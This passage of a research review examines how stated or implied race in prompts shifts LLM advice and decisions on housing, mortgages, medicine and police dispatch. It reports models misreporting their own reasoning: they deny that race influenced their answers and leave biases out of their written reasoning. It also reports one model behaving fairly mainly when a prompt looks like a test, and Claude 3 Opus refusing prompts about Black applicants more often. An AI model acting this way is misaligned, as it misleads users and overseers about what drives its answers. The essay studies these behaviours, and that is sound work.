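Repeating an identical prompt controls for random sampling, but adding a racial label also makes the prompt longer and introduces a person. A placebo descriptor does both but is irrelevant to the task. *Cultural Conditioning or Placebo?* (Mukherjee, Adilazuarda and colleagues, 2024) used details such as a house number or a favourite planet as placebos. If "I live at number 45" changes the answers as much as "I am Black" does, the change probably has little to do with race.

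Schäfer and colleagues compared demographic prompts with placebo prompts by having GPT-4o and Claude rate how offensive or polite a text was on a five-point scale. The demographic prompts gave the model a persona with a gender, race, age, occupation and education, while the placebo prompts gave it a height, a star sign, a house number, something the persona enjoyed and a favourite colour. The demographic profiles changed GPT-4o's offensiveness ratings by an average of 0.19 points. The change was 0.22 for profiles that included "Black or African American" and 0.18 for those with "White", so most of it was common to both. Some placebo details changed the ratings more than these profiles did.

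Schäfer and colleagues still concluded that the demographic details had a real influence, because their effects were more systematic than those of the placebos, which followed no pattern. They measured the size of each change but not its direction, so changes with no consistent direction also look like influence. They also ran each experiment only once, so some of the change in both the demographic and placebo results may be sampling noise.

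In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) use paraphrases as a control for demographic edits. When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they only paraphrased one sentence, it changed its answer in 14.1%. Because larger edits change answers more, they then made the control stricter by having each paraphrase alter about as many tokens as the demographic edit. In a separate test of gender and writing style on clinical cases, 14 of 24 effects exceeded the noise from repeated sampling, but only 2 of those 14 exceeded the effect of a matched paraphrase.

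They also compared the effect of changing a person's stated race with that of a matched paraphrase, using 70 yes-or-no decisions from an existing test of discrimination. On Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, describing the person as Black instead of white raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average, enough to turn a 50% chance into 73%. Yet none of the 14 changes to race, gender or age had a significantly larger effect than a matched paraphrase.

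That null result is weaker than it looks, because Yang and colleagues measured how much the answers moved and not which way. Paraphrases that raise the log-odds by one unit in half of the decisions and lower them by one in the other half would produce as much movement as a label that raises them by one every time, but only the label would favour a group. Direction mattered in Yang and colleagues' own experiment on gender, which used professional biographies. Changing a man to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" as against "nurse" by about 0.5, although the share of answers it flipped was only 0.7 percentage points higher than for a paraphrase. A test of direction might have found a similar effect for race.

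*Hearsay* has no placebo condition, such as a prompt about "a left-handed accountant". GPT-5.4 might have invented just as many diagnoses for that patient, in which case the increase in diagnoses came from describing any patient at all. That effect would explain less of the 24-point gap between the two young women, whose descriptions differ by one word.

### Answer formats and templates

The form models had to fill in may also have affected Vohra's results. In 62 of Claude's 94 melanoma answers, the written reasoning acknowledged that the image was missing, but the diagnosis field still contained melanoma. Someone reading the reasoning would count those 62 as refusals, while hospital software reading the field would record a cancer. Vohra's prompt also began by saying there was one attachment, and the form asked for a diagnosis. Claude might have refused more often if the question had been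 open.

Forcing a model to choose can create a gap where there was none. In *Beyond the Name* (2026), models compared pairs of résumés with different cultural markers. When they had to pick a winner, they overwhelmingly chose whichever résumé came first, and the minority résumés appeared to be selected at only 0.39 times the rate of the Anglo ones, which would suggest severe discrimination in employment terms. When ties were allowed, seven of the nine models declared one in at least 94% of comparisons, and the gap disappeared.

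Templates cause a different problem. To make thousands of minimal pairs with little effort, researchers write a sentence with a blank and insert one racial label after another, as in "A ___ cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons or comics." In *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026) found the oddly negative readings of "white" sentences, described earlier, across three sets of templates. These readings were often about as negative as those for African Americans. They also appeared when the researchers asked the models for a judgement without the extra training used in the other experiments, so the training can't be the whole cause.

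Kohankhaki and colleagues still suspect that the unusual wording causes the distortion, citing similar oddities for the genders and sexualities usually treated as defaults. They haven't proved it, because testing it properly would require training a model from scratch on text that labels every group consistently. The distortion may also be shrinking. The widest gap between groups in how often a model misclassified harmless sentences as negative was 0.207 for Llama 2 13B and 0.020 for the newer Llama 3 8B.

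If they are right, some published gaps between Black and white are too small or point the wrong way. Kohankhaki and colleagues suggest testing "a CEO" alongside "a White CEO", or putting a placeholder such as "[RACE]" where the label would go. "A CEO" serves as a baseline with no racial cue, but they point out that readers and models may sometimes, but not always, assume an unlabelled CEO is white. Stating "white" is less of a problem in *Hearsay* than in most template studies, since people do describe themselves as white when they give a doctor their details.

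### One at a time or side by side

A model normally receives the two prompts in a minimal pair separately. A recruiter's software may instead put two candidates in the same prompt and ask for a comparison. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, tested whether this makes a difference. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a standard American English version that had the same meaning. Three models scored the tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, rudeness and laziness, first one at a time and then in pairs.

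The models gave the standard versions better scores on nearly every trait even when they rated one tweet at a time. Kondapally and colleagues measured the gap with Cohen's d, the average difference between paired scores divided by the standard deviation of those differences. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. For DeepSeek-V3, d was on average 52% larger when the two tweets appeared together. The gaps also grew on most traits for the other two models, although some further versions of Llama showed no consistent increase.

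Seeing the two versions together probably widens the gap by drawing attention to the only difference between them. A forced choice can't explain the wider gap, because the models could give both tweets the same score. When each tweet came with a label such as "This tweet is written in SAE" (standard American English), the side-by-side gaps grew further for DeepSeek-V3 and the OpenAI model in the study. When the models saw one tweet at a time, the same labels reduced the gap for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama.

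These labels named a dialect, not a race, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about stated race. It does suggest that a model can seem careful when it judges one Black applicant at a time and still favour the white applicant when it compares the two. The résumé study suggests otherwise, because most models in it called the comparison a tie when allowed to. But the tweets differed in every line and the résumés only in a few cultural markers, which may be easier for a model to disregard than a whole way of writing.

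## What changes when users state their own race and ask for advice?

Users who mention their race when they ask for advice may want the chatbot to take it into account, so a change in the answer is harder to judge than a change in a diagnosis. A Black student who gets a list of historically Black colleges may have wanted one, or the model may have produced it only because it associates Black students with those colleges.

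### Universities and neighbourhoods

Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, sent about 120,000 invented requests to seven chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. In half the requests, a high school senior gave their grades and asked for five American universities. In the other half, a recent graduate moving to New York, Los Angeles or Chicago gave a budget and asked for five neighbourhoods. The data in the revised version of the paper date from February 2025.

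Some requests contained no hint of the user's race. Others implied it through dialect or an affiliation such as a club, job or hobby. The models had generated these affiliations as typical of a racial group, so the test used the cues most likely to signal race to them. Another set of requests stated race with the sentence "Keep in mind that I am Black" (or white, Hispanic or Asian).

For each answer, the researchers used US government data to calculate the mean share of the user's race in the recommended places:

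mean share = (1 / number of places) × sum of (people of the user's race in a place / all people in that place)

If the five neighbourhoods in an answer are 10%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 80% Black, the mean share for a Black user is 30%. These were the average results for Black users who asked about neighbourhoods:

| Model | No race | Dialect | Affiliation | Stated race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.1% | 13.2% | 18.7% | 36.6% |
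| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 12.5% | 19.7% | 34.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 9.4% | 9.4% | 16.6% | 20.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.2% | 8.9% | 19.6% | 50.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8.9% | 10.4% | 20.6% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11.3% | 11.7% | 30.8% | 44.6% |

(Claude 3.5 Sonnet is missing here because the published table repeats its university figures in the columns for neighbourhoods.)

Dialect made almost no difference, an affiliation made some, and stating race made by far the most. The university results were similar, except that affiliations had less effect. The universities GPT-4o mini recommended were 11% Black on average with no cue or with an affiliation, but 30% Black when the user stated their race.

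The wording of the statement probably explains part of this order. Kantharuban and colleagues deliberately included the instruction "keep in mind" to signal that the user wanted race to count. The last column therefore combines the effects of the label and of a request to use it, and "I am Black" alone might have changed the answers less. The title of *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) suggests that the type of implied cue matters too.

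Very different kinds of advice can also produce the same average. Suppose a typical university on GPT-4o mini's lists is 11% Black and a historically Black one is 80% Black. A list of five with one historically Black university then averages 25%, and a list with two averages 39%. The 30% average for Black students could mean that nearly everyone got one or two such universities alongside the usual suggestions, or that about a quarter of the students got only historically Black universities and the rest got none. Most people would find the first kind of advice much easier to defend.

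### Did the models exaggerate where people live?

The rise in mean share is a cue effect, so it doesn't show amplification. For that, Kantharuban and colleagues compared the neighbourhoods that each model recommended to users who stated their race with the places where people of that race actually live. They measured variety with normalised entropy:

variety = −[Σ p(n) × log p(n)] / log d

Here p(n) is the share of recommendations that went to neighbourhood n, and d is the number of neighbourhoods. The score is 1 if every neighbourhood comes up equally often and 0 if the model always recommends the same one. For Black users of GPT-4o mini the score was 0.48, while the real distribution of Black residents scores 0.77. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.11. The neighbourhoods it suggested to Black users contain 7.8% of the Black population of the three cities, compared with over half for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

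The low variety could come from a short list of popular places that the models recommend whatever the user's race, so these figures don't necessarily show that the models reduce Black life in a city to a few famous neighbourhoods. If the three cities had 300 neighbourhoods between them and a model named the same five in each city every time, its score would be log 15 / log 300 = 0.47, almost the same as GPT-4o mini's. The researchers also noticed that models repeated the same generic options unless the user gave more detail. And the imaginary users were all recent graduates, who wouldn't live in the same mix of neighbourhoods as families and pensioners.

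Kantharuban and colleagues reported variety only for users who stated their race, so we can't use the no-race condition to see how much of the low variety came from the label. The results for white users are a partial substitute. GPT-4o mini scored 0.51 for them, compared with 0.87 for where white people live, a shortfall of 0.36. The shortfall for Black users was 0.29. Five of the seven models had a larger shortfall for white users, while the two Llama models had a larger one for Black users. Most of the missing variety therefore probably comes from how chatbots recommend places to anyone.

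Variety is an indirect measure of exaggeration because it ignores who lives in the neighbourhoods a model repeats. A more direct test would compare GPT-4o mini's 36.6% with the Black share of the neighbourhood where the average Black resident lives. In a city as segregated as Chicago, that share may well be higher than 36.6%. If so, the label moves Black users toward Black neighbourhoods, but the model's recommendations are still less segregated than the city.

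### The answer for a user who gives no race

When users didn't mention race, the models' answers most resembled those for white users. In the six models in the table, adding "I am white" changed the white share of the recommended neighbourhoods by −2 to +4 points, while adding "I am Black" raised the Black share by 11 to 43 points. Kantharuban and colleagues conclude that white users get suitable recommendations without effort, while everyone else has to disclose their race to get the same service. *Racial Steering by Large Language Models* (2024), which put 168,000 housing prompts to GPT-4, also reported "default whiteness".

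Some of this asymmetry would appear even in a calibrated model, because stating the largest group's race changes the answer least. The finding also depends on the format of the answer. The main experiment required a structured data format, but in a smaller check on neighbourhoods the models replied in ordinary sentences, as they do for most users. Stating "white" then raised the white share in all seven models, by 1 point for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 18 for GPT-4o. The increases for Black users were larger, at 20 to 39 points, but GPT-4o's shift for white users was more than twice its shift for Asian users. In ordinary conversation, then, the answer given when no race was stated was closer to a white user's answer than to a Black user's, but it wasn't the same as the white user's.

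### "Did my race influence your recommendations?"

After each set of recommendations, Kantharuban and colleagues asked the models this question and required a yes or a no. When users stated their race, the models nearly always answered yes for Black and Hispanic users, less reliably for Asian users who asked about universities, and almost never for white users. When the prompt only implied the user's race, the models answered yes at most 7.7% of the time.

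Many of the denials were misleading. When the models answered that race had played no part in their advice to Black users, the recommended neighbourhoods still had a Black share 2 to 7 percentage points higher than in the no-race condition, compared with 15 to 48 points higher when they answered that it had. The denied shifts were therefore usually the small ones, and most of these followed an implied cue.

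Kantharuban and colleagues argue that the denials take away users' control, since people can't correct an assumption they don't know about. That is a fair complaint, but a chatbot has no record of what caused its earlier answer. It predicts its reply to the follow-up question like any other text, so the denials are not deliberate concealment. Some of them may also be accurate. If a user mentions volunteering with a group in a Black neighbourhood, the model might recommend places near that group because of the volunteering, without guessing the user's race.

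Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning can leave out factors that affect the answer. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) looked for factors that changed models' decisions, on loan applications for example, without appearing in the written reasoning. It found 30 in six of its models. The exception was Grok 4.1 Fast, which mentioned 10 of the 30 and wasn't significantly affected by another 17. QwQ-32B, which was trained to reason at length, had as many unmentioned biases on loan applications as a related model without that training.

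### Service or stereotype?

The case for using a stated race is that some people need different information. Egede, Al Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Culturally Informed AI Assistants*, give the example of Black travellers in the United States, who may want to know about "sundown towns", places with a history of forcing racial minorities to leave by sunset. They compared ChatGPT with ChatBlackGPT, an assistant that Black developers built for Black users, by closely reading their answers to only four prompts about Black culture and travel. The two had a similar tone and gave much of the same advice, but ChatBlackGPT added history that ChatGPT left out, such as why historically Black colleges exist and what they mean to Black communities.

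The case against tailoring advice to race is that race is a poor guide to what a particular person wants. For decades, lenders and estate agents kept Black Americans out of many neighbourhoods, and a chatbot that guesses where a Black user would like to live may steer them away from those same neighbourhoods. Kantharuban and colleagues found further signs of guesswork in the reasons that models gave for their recommendations. Among users who stated their race, "STEM-focused" was typical of answers to Asian students and "agricultural" of answers to Black students, although grades and preferences didn't differ between the groups. The second example is less convincing because "Greensboro" came right after "agricultural" on the list of typical words, so "agricultural" may simply come from the name of North Carolina Agricultural and Technical State University, a historically Black university in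 Greensboro.

Mean shares can't settle this dispute, because a welcome recommendation and a presumptuous one count the same. The next step is to ask users, which neither study did. In *Finding A Voice* (2025), speakers of African American English rated chatbots that used their dialect. They preferred a spoken chatbot with an African American voice and a few subtle features of the dialect. They rated the text versions poorly, so developers can't assume that Black users will like a chatbot that writes as they speak.

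Ratings also have limits, since people can be satisfied with an answer because it confirms a stereotype, including one about their own group. In interviews for *Stereotypically Yours* (2026), many users said AI companions presented as belonging to a particular race should behave differently from a standard companion. One Asian participant expected an Asian companion to be more polite, which matches an old stereotype of Asians as submissive.

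A study of autism offers a way to measure whether models assume that users fit a stereotype. Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, had models choose between two courses of action, such as joining colleagues for drinks or going home. They measured how the advice changed when users said they had a stereotypical trait, such as being introverted, instead of its opposite, and then how it changed when users said only that they were autistic. If both statements moved the advice in the same direction, the model was treating the diagnosis as though it were the trait. Most models did this for four of the 12 stereotypes tested, and the models told autistic users more often to avoid social events, confrontation, new experiences and romance. Some autistic interviewees found this advice supportive, while others found it infantilising.

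A test for race could compare how "I am Black" and "I want to live in a mostly Black neighbourhood" change a model's housing recommendations. If the two sentences changed them equally, the model would be making recommendations as if every Black user had this preference. Surveys of people moving house could then show what share of Black movers have it.

*Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) proposes checking whether a model's responses still reflect differences between individuals once they state their demographic group. If two Black students with different interests get more similar lists after stating their race, the model has used their race in place of what they said about themselves. Even if a model passed all these tests, it would still be unclear when it should use race at all, which is partly a moral question.

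### Newer models

The chatbots in *Stereotype or Personalization?* are now old. The most relevant test of newer ones is *CompAIssionate Other* (Goel, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which studied requests for emotional support. The researchers took social media posts by people in distress, none of which mentioned race or another social identity, and added a sentence such as "I'm Black" or "I'm White" at the start. Other versions had no added sentence or a placebo ("student" or "teacher"). The prompts didn't tell the models to "keep in mind" the added information or use it in any way.

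The models recognised the risk of suicide and offered crisis resources about equally often whatever identity the user stated, but their explanations of the distress changed. In one set of posts, Gemini 3.8 Flash attributed the distress to the user's identity in 8.7% of replies to marginalised groups and 0.3% of replies to majority groups. The highest rate for Black users was 12%, from Qwen3.5-9B. The rate for placebos never exceeded 1.4%. In one post, the user had always supported their friends and now felt alone. The reply discussed one-sided friendships when no identity was stated. When the post included "I'm Black", the reply mentioned that people often expect Black people to be the "strong" or "happy" ones in a group.

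An explanation like that may be right for some users, as Goel and colleagues acknowledge, but nothing in the post supported it. The same label could also bring a benefit. Between 8% and 16% of replies to Black and Muslim users included a resource specific to their group, perhaps sometimes alongside a stereotype. The effect varied widely among newer models. It was largest in Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.5-9B, small in MedGemma 1.5 and almost absent in Phi-4-mini. It was also small in two models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B.

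Evidence on housing is less consistent. Samad, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment*, had seven models, mostly of the same generation as those in the earlier study, act as an estate agent and suggest postcodes to a homebuyer of a stated race. When the prompt gave only the buyer's race and the city, one model steered Black buyers toward areas with more Black residents in each of New York, Chicago and Houston, and three did so in Los Angeles. When the prompt added the buyer's preferences, two models steered Black buyers in Houston away from such areas. Some of this variation may be noise, because each model gave only 20 answers per race and city in the simplest condition.

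In a more recent, informal trial reported by The Penn Gazette, the urban planning scholar Elizabeth Delmelle asked ChatGPT about raising small children in Kensington, a district of Philadelphia. It advised against most of the area. When Delmelle added that the family was Black and asked whether this changed the advice, ChatGPT called Kensington a fine option. Asking the question may have encouraged ChatGPT to change its advice, but it's hard to see how a family's race could make a district safer for small children.

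The results were very different when models had to choose from a fixed list. In *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum*, Lo (2026) gave two versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 the details of 120 New York flats and a renter's requirements, and asked for the best five. Some requests included a name common among Black Americans, and others included a name common among white Americans. The names did not significantly affect the rent, commute or kind of neighbourhood of the flats the models recommended.

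In Lo's test, the models had the rent, size and commute of every flat, which left little room for assumptions about the renter. Research on school counselling also suggests that such detail reduces the effect of race. Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models*, found that racial labels changed the ratings of six recent models, including GPT-5.2, by an average of 0.15 points on a four-point scale when the prompt included almost nothing else about the student. With average grades and attendance figures in the prompt, the change was 0.06 points. But Lo's renters never stated their race, and they didn't ask an open question about where to live. A recent graduate who tells GPT-5.6 "I am Black" and asks for five neighbourhoods might still get a different list.

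## How does a stated race change decisions about a person?

Unlike users who state their own race, a mortgage applicant or a patient usually can't read the answer and object to it, because a lender or a doctor writes the prompt and reads the reply. In experiments on such decisions, stating that an applicant was Black led to worse mortgage offers, but stating that a suspect was Black made no overall difference to most emergency calls. In a broad set of yes-or-no decisions, stating that a person was Black made a favourable answer more likely.

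### Mortgage applications

Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, had language models act as mortgage underwriters. The August 2025 version uses 1,000 real applications that American lenders received in 2022. The researchers made six copies of each application, one for each combination of race (Black or white) and credit score (640, 715 or 790). The prompt also gave the applicant's income, debts and state, the size of the loan and the value of the property. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo had to approve or deny each loan and choose an interest rate between 3% and 10%.

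GPT-4 Turbo approved Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than white applicants with identical applications, and it suggested interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher for them. Bowen and colleagues calculated that a white applicant's credit score would have to fall by about 120 points to have the same effect on approval, and by about 30 points to have the same effect on the interest rate. The 120-point figure is so high partly because credit scores had little effect on approval. A 61-point rise in the score increased the approval rate by only 4.3 percentage points.

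Other copies of the applications left race out. Compared with those copies, applications that stated a race did slightly better when the applicant was white or Asian and worse when the applicant was Black or Hispanic. The gap between Black and white applicants therefore combines a penalty for Black applicants with a small bonus for white applicants.

All eight models in the study, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, suggested higher interest rates for Black applicants. The gap in approval rates between Black and white applicants varied more. Meta's two Llama 3 models approved at least 99% of applications, which left almost no room for a gap. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had a gap of 9.8 points, and it gave a usable answer to only 74% of the prompts about Black applicants, compared with nearly 100% of those about white applicants. A typical refusal cited "the inclusion of race as a factor", although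 the prompts about white applicants included race too. The 9.8-point gap excludes these refusals, so it understates how differently Opus handled the two groups.

Bowen and colleagues also tested implied race, which affected GPT-4 Turbo's decisions much less than the label did. A name that most people perceive as Black lowered the approval rate by 1.3 points and raised the interest rate by 0.10 points compared with a name they perceive as white. Moving the applicant from the city with the smallest Black share of residents in a state to the one with the largest raised the interest rate by 0.06 points and had no significant effect on approval.

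The gaps were widest for the riskiest loans. For applicants with a credit score of 654, the approval gap was 13.3 points and the interest gap was 0.47 points. On an average loan of 334,000 dollars, the higher rate would cost a Black borrower about 35,700 dollars over 30 years. High debt relative to income and a large loan relative to the property's value also widened the gaps.

Part of the pattern in approvals is arithmetic. The study's average approval rate and its estimated effects imply these rates for GPT-4 Turbo:

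| Credit score | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Gap | White odds of approval divided by Black odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 654 | 93.4% | 80.1% | 13.3 points | 3.5 |
| 715 | 95.3% | 86.8% | 8.5 points | 3.1 |
| 776 | 97.2% | 93.5% | 3.7 points | 2.4 |

The gap in percentage points is more than three times as large in the top row as in the bottom row, but the odds ratio is only about one and a half times as large. Nearly everyone with good credit gets a loan, so the same bias against Black applicants produces a smaller gap in percentage points. Interest rates have no such ceiling, yet the racial gap in rates also nearly doubled, from 0.24 percentage points at a credit score of 776 to 0.47 at 654. GPT-4 Turbo therefore seems to have penalised Black applicants more heavily when the rest of their application was weak.

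### Did the extra interest match a real risk?

A lender might reply that the model had picked up a real difference in risk. To check, the researchers took another 1,000 loans, all approved by real lenders, for which they knew the true credit score, the borrower's race and whether the borrower later fell behind on payments. Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026), in conference slides with the same title as the study, give the extra interest for Black borrowers in percentage points:

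| Who set the rate | Before adjusting for credit risk | After adjusting |
|---|---|---|
| Real lenders | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, race not stated | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, race stated | 0.68 | 0.43 |

The model's adjusted gap was 0.43 points, compared with 0.03 for the lenders, so the model amplified the gap by 0.40 points. Almost all of this increase came from stating race in the prompt, since the same model's gap was close to the lenders' when the prompt left race out.

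Black borrowers did not fall behind on payments significantly more often than others, and Bowen and colleagues conclude that the extra interest probably wouldn't maximise a lender's profit. The data support this only loosely. After adjustment, Black borrowers fell behind 2.5 percentage points less often, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11 points less often to 6 points more often. A credit score one standard deviation lower went with about 7 points more late payment and 0.49 points more interest from GPT-4 Turbo. At that rate, 0.43 points of extra interest would match a late-payment rate about 6 points higher, which is roughly the upper limit of the confidence interval. The sample also contains no rejected applicants. The label probably made the model overestimate the risk, but a larger sample would be needed to be sure. Even a real difference in risk wouldn't excuse the practice,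 because American law prohibits lenders from using race in these decisions.

Putting "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each question eliminated the approval gap and reduced the interest gap from 0.35 to 0.14 points, even though the race label was still in the prompt. The instruction lowered the suggested rates by about 0.11 points for white applicants and 0.32 points for Black applicants. An instruction to comply with fair-lending law removed only about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the interest gap.

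### Heart patients

An earlier medical study found a similar disadvantage. In *ChatGPT Exhibits Gender and Racial Biases in Acute Coronary Syndrome Management* (2023), Zhang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues asked ChatGPT 3.5 how to treat a 65-year-old with chest pain. The patient had one of three conditions: STEMI, a heart attack with the clearest pattern on a heart tracing; NSTEMI, a heart attack with a subtler pattern; or unstable angina, chest pain at rest without signs of heart damage. The prompt described the patient as Caucasian, African American or Hispanic, or gave no race. The researchers ran each version of each question 200 times.

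The study reports on high-dose statins, which lower cholesterol, in two easily confused settings: treatment for the patients with chest pain and prevention for 55-year-olds at a routine check-up.

| Recommendation | White | Black | Race not stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-dose statin for chest pain | 67.0% | 60.0% | 67.2% |
| High-dose statin at a check-up | 40.5% | 30.2% | 40.5% |
| Imaging of the heart's arteries or a stress test for chest pain | 96.2% | 82.5% | 96.3% |

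Hispanic patients received the fewest statins in both settings, at 46.8% and 18.7%.

Because the white and no-race columns are similar, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model's default patient resembled a white one. But the exact match at the check-up is partly a coincidence. In the first 200 answers, the rate was 64.5% for white patients and 56.0% with no race stated. The totals imply rates of 16.5% and 25.0% in the other 200. The word "Caucasian" seems to have raised the rate in the first set and lowered it by the same amount in the second, so the differences cancel out in the average.

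The gap in imaging and stress tests came entirely from patients with unstable angina. ChatGPT recommended one of these tests for every patient with a heart attack, whatever their race. For unstable angina, it did so for 86.5% of white patients, 37.5% of Black patients and 83.0% of patients with no stated race. Zhang and colleagues point out that guidelines are less explicit for unstable angina, so the recommendation depends more on the model.

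Statins don't fit this account as well. The gap for patients with chest pain came from STEMI, the clearest kind of heart attack, for which the model recommended statins to 55.0% of white patients and 27.5% of Black patients. For unstable angina, it recommended them slightly more often to Black patients than to white patients (53.5% against 48.0%, a difference within the range of chance). The model's consistency without a race label may predict a gap better than the medical guidelines do. When the prompt gave no race, the model recommended statins only 46.5% of the time for STEMI and 57.0% for unstable angina. The label clearly disadvantaged Black patients only for STEMI, so inconsistency seems to make a gap possible without guaranteeing one.

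ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date. Young and Matthews's first experiment on pain treatment was inconclusive, so it doesn't show whether newer models have similar gaps.

### A diagnosis that changed

*MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models answer illustrated medical exam questions by reading the image or by taking shortcuts. One question describes a 52-year-old woman with breathlessness, weight loss and a dry cough, and offers five diagnoses. Given the text and the scans, GPT-5.4-mini correctly chose a rare tumour that grows from the lining of blood vessels. When the researchers added "The patient self-identifies as Black", the model switched to sarcoidosis and cited her race as one reason. GPT-5.4 also often named sarcoidosis for Black patients in Vohra's experiment without images.

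Sarcoidosis is more common among Black Americans, so some shift toward it is reasonable. Suppose, for example, that the scans give odds of 2 to 1 in favour of the tumour, and that sarcoidosis is three times as common among Black patients while the tumour is equally common in everyone. Stating that the patient is Black would then change the odds to 3 to 2 in favour of sarcoidosis, and a calibrated model would change its answer. If the scans had favoured the tumour by 20 to 1, the model should not change its answer. Judging whether a switched answer reflects a sensible update or an exaggerated one therefore requires knowing the probabilities behind it.

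Wang and colleagues chose this question as a striking example, and it is the only one they present in which a racial label changed the diagnosis. Adding the sentence "The patient is uninsured and reports limited financial resources" to another question also changed the diagnosis, from sarcoidosis, which was correct, to tuberculosis. In a third, saying that the patient needed a Spanish interpreter changed the diagnosis from the correct parasitic infection to a different one. Neither addition mentioned exposure to an infection.

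In a wider test, the same researchers instead removed social details from 302 exam questions. The models' explanations relied on race, ethnicity or origin in 372 answers. In 69 of these, the model was right with the detail and wrong without it. So a racial description in an exam question can help a model find the answer the examiner had in mind. If exam writers tend to mention race when it points to the diagnosis, a model that learned from exam questions could treat any mention of race as a hint, which may be part of what went wrong in the case of the woman with the cough.

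### Emergency calls about "a Black man"

Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found much smaller effects in *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, and the largest went against the stereotype. They gave 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, transcripts of invented emergency calls. The models chose one of five priority levels, from 1 (no officer needed) to 5 (an immediate response by specialists). In five scenarios, the caller either described the suspect as a Black man or did not mention the suspect's race. Each model rated each version 30 times in English and 30 times in Mandarin, with small changes to how the call opened and closed.

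These are the average changes in priority when the caller said that the suspect was Black:

| Scenario | English | Mandarin Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycle theft overnight, with a neighbour who saw the suspect | −0.029 (not significant) | +0.022 (not significant) |
| Random stabbing in progress at a park | About 0 | About 0 |
| Street fight in progress between two men | About 0 | About 0 |
| Drunk, aggressive man outside a bar | +0.116 | +0.062 (not significant) |
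| Man who followed the caller home | −0.220 | −0.110 (not significant) |

In the scenario outside the bar, five of the 11 models raised the priority in English and none lowered it, which is consistent with a stereotype of Black men as dangerous. When a man had followed the caller home, seven models lowered the priority in English. DeepSeek V3.2 lowered it by 1.13 levels on average and GPT-5.2 by 0.50. Only ByteDance's UI-TARS raised it in either language.

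Guey and colleagues take the drop as evidence against the idea that models simply amplify stereotypes. That seems right, but the experiment measured only a cue effect, not a group gap, because no caller described a white man. Any description might lower the priority, perhaps because a caller who can describe the man sounds less panicked. In that case, the models would have treated a white suspect the same way. For the bicycle theft, the average may also hide that some models raised the priority while others lowered it.

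It is also unclear who benefits from the lower priority. A less urgent police response to a Black suspect could spare an innocent man a dangerous encounter, but the caller, who has just reached home after being followed for several blocks, may wait longer for help. Unlike a mortgage decision, which helps or harms the applicant whose race is stated, this decision affects both the suspect and the caller, so a shift against the stereotype can still hurt one of them.

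### Labels that bring favourable treatment

An earlier study found a clearer reversal. In 2023, Alex Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic published *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, which tested the company's model Claude 2 on 70 kinds of yes-or-no decision about a person, designed so that "yes" was the favourable answer. Without any special instructions, the model tended to favour women over men and non-white people over white people, and to disfavour older people. The racial pattern also appeared in a later model, Llama 3.1 70B, where Yang and colleagues found the shift in favour of Black people using the same set of decisions.

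Favourable treatment may depend on how openly the prompt states a person's race. Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, gave 14 models 100 everyday moral dilemmas in three versions. One had no demographic information, one stated the race and gender of the people involved, and one hid the same facts in a logic puzzle that the model had to solve. Replacing the labels with puzzles made the models 4.4 points more likely to switch to the option that was worse for the person in question, while the rate of switching to the better option hardly changed. The increase remained among correctly solved puzzles.

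Shafiei and colleagues call this performative compliance, meaning that the model behaves fairly when a label makes the prompt look like a fairness test, and less fairly when it has to work out the same facts. A simpler explanation could be that hard puzzles disturb moral judgements generally. The model also favoured white people and men less when it had to solve puzzles, which would not be expected if it were simply protecting minorities. None of the three versions included a puzzle about something irrelevant, such as star signs, which would have shown how much of the shift came from the puzzle itself.

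### Why the direction changes

In the mortgage study, a stated race had several times the effect of a name that implied it. The stated race should have had the smaller effect if post-training teaches models to recognise a fairness test. The comparison is imperfect because a name is a weaker signal of race than the word "Black", but a label that reliably prompted fair treatment should not have produced a gap of 8.5 points at all. The models had also learned the relevant principles. Bowen and colleagues note that the leading models' training text includes the lending laws, and when they asked GPT-4 Turbo whether it would discriminate in evaluating loans, it replied that it did not take personal characteristics into account.

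Such a habit doesn't always prevent bias. Claude 3 Opus's refusals suggest that the word "Black" triggered some caution that "white" did not, but when the model did answer, it approved fewer Black mortgage applicants. Newer training may have made the caution more consistent, which would fit the small effects in the emergency calls. But the age of the models can't fully explain the differences, because Claude 2, which is older than Claude 3 Opus, favoured non-white people. Finding out what post-training does inside a model requires different methods.

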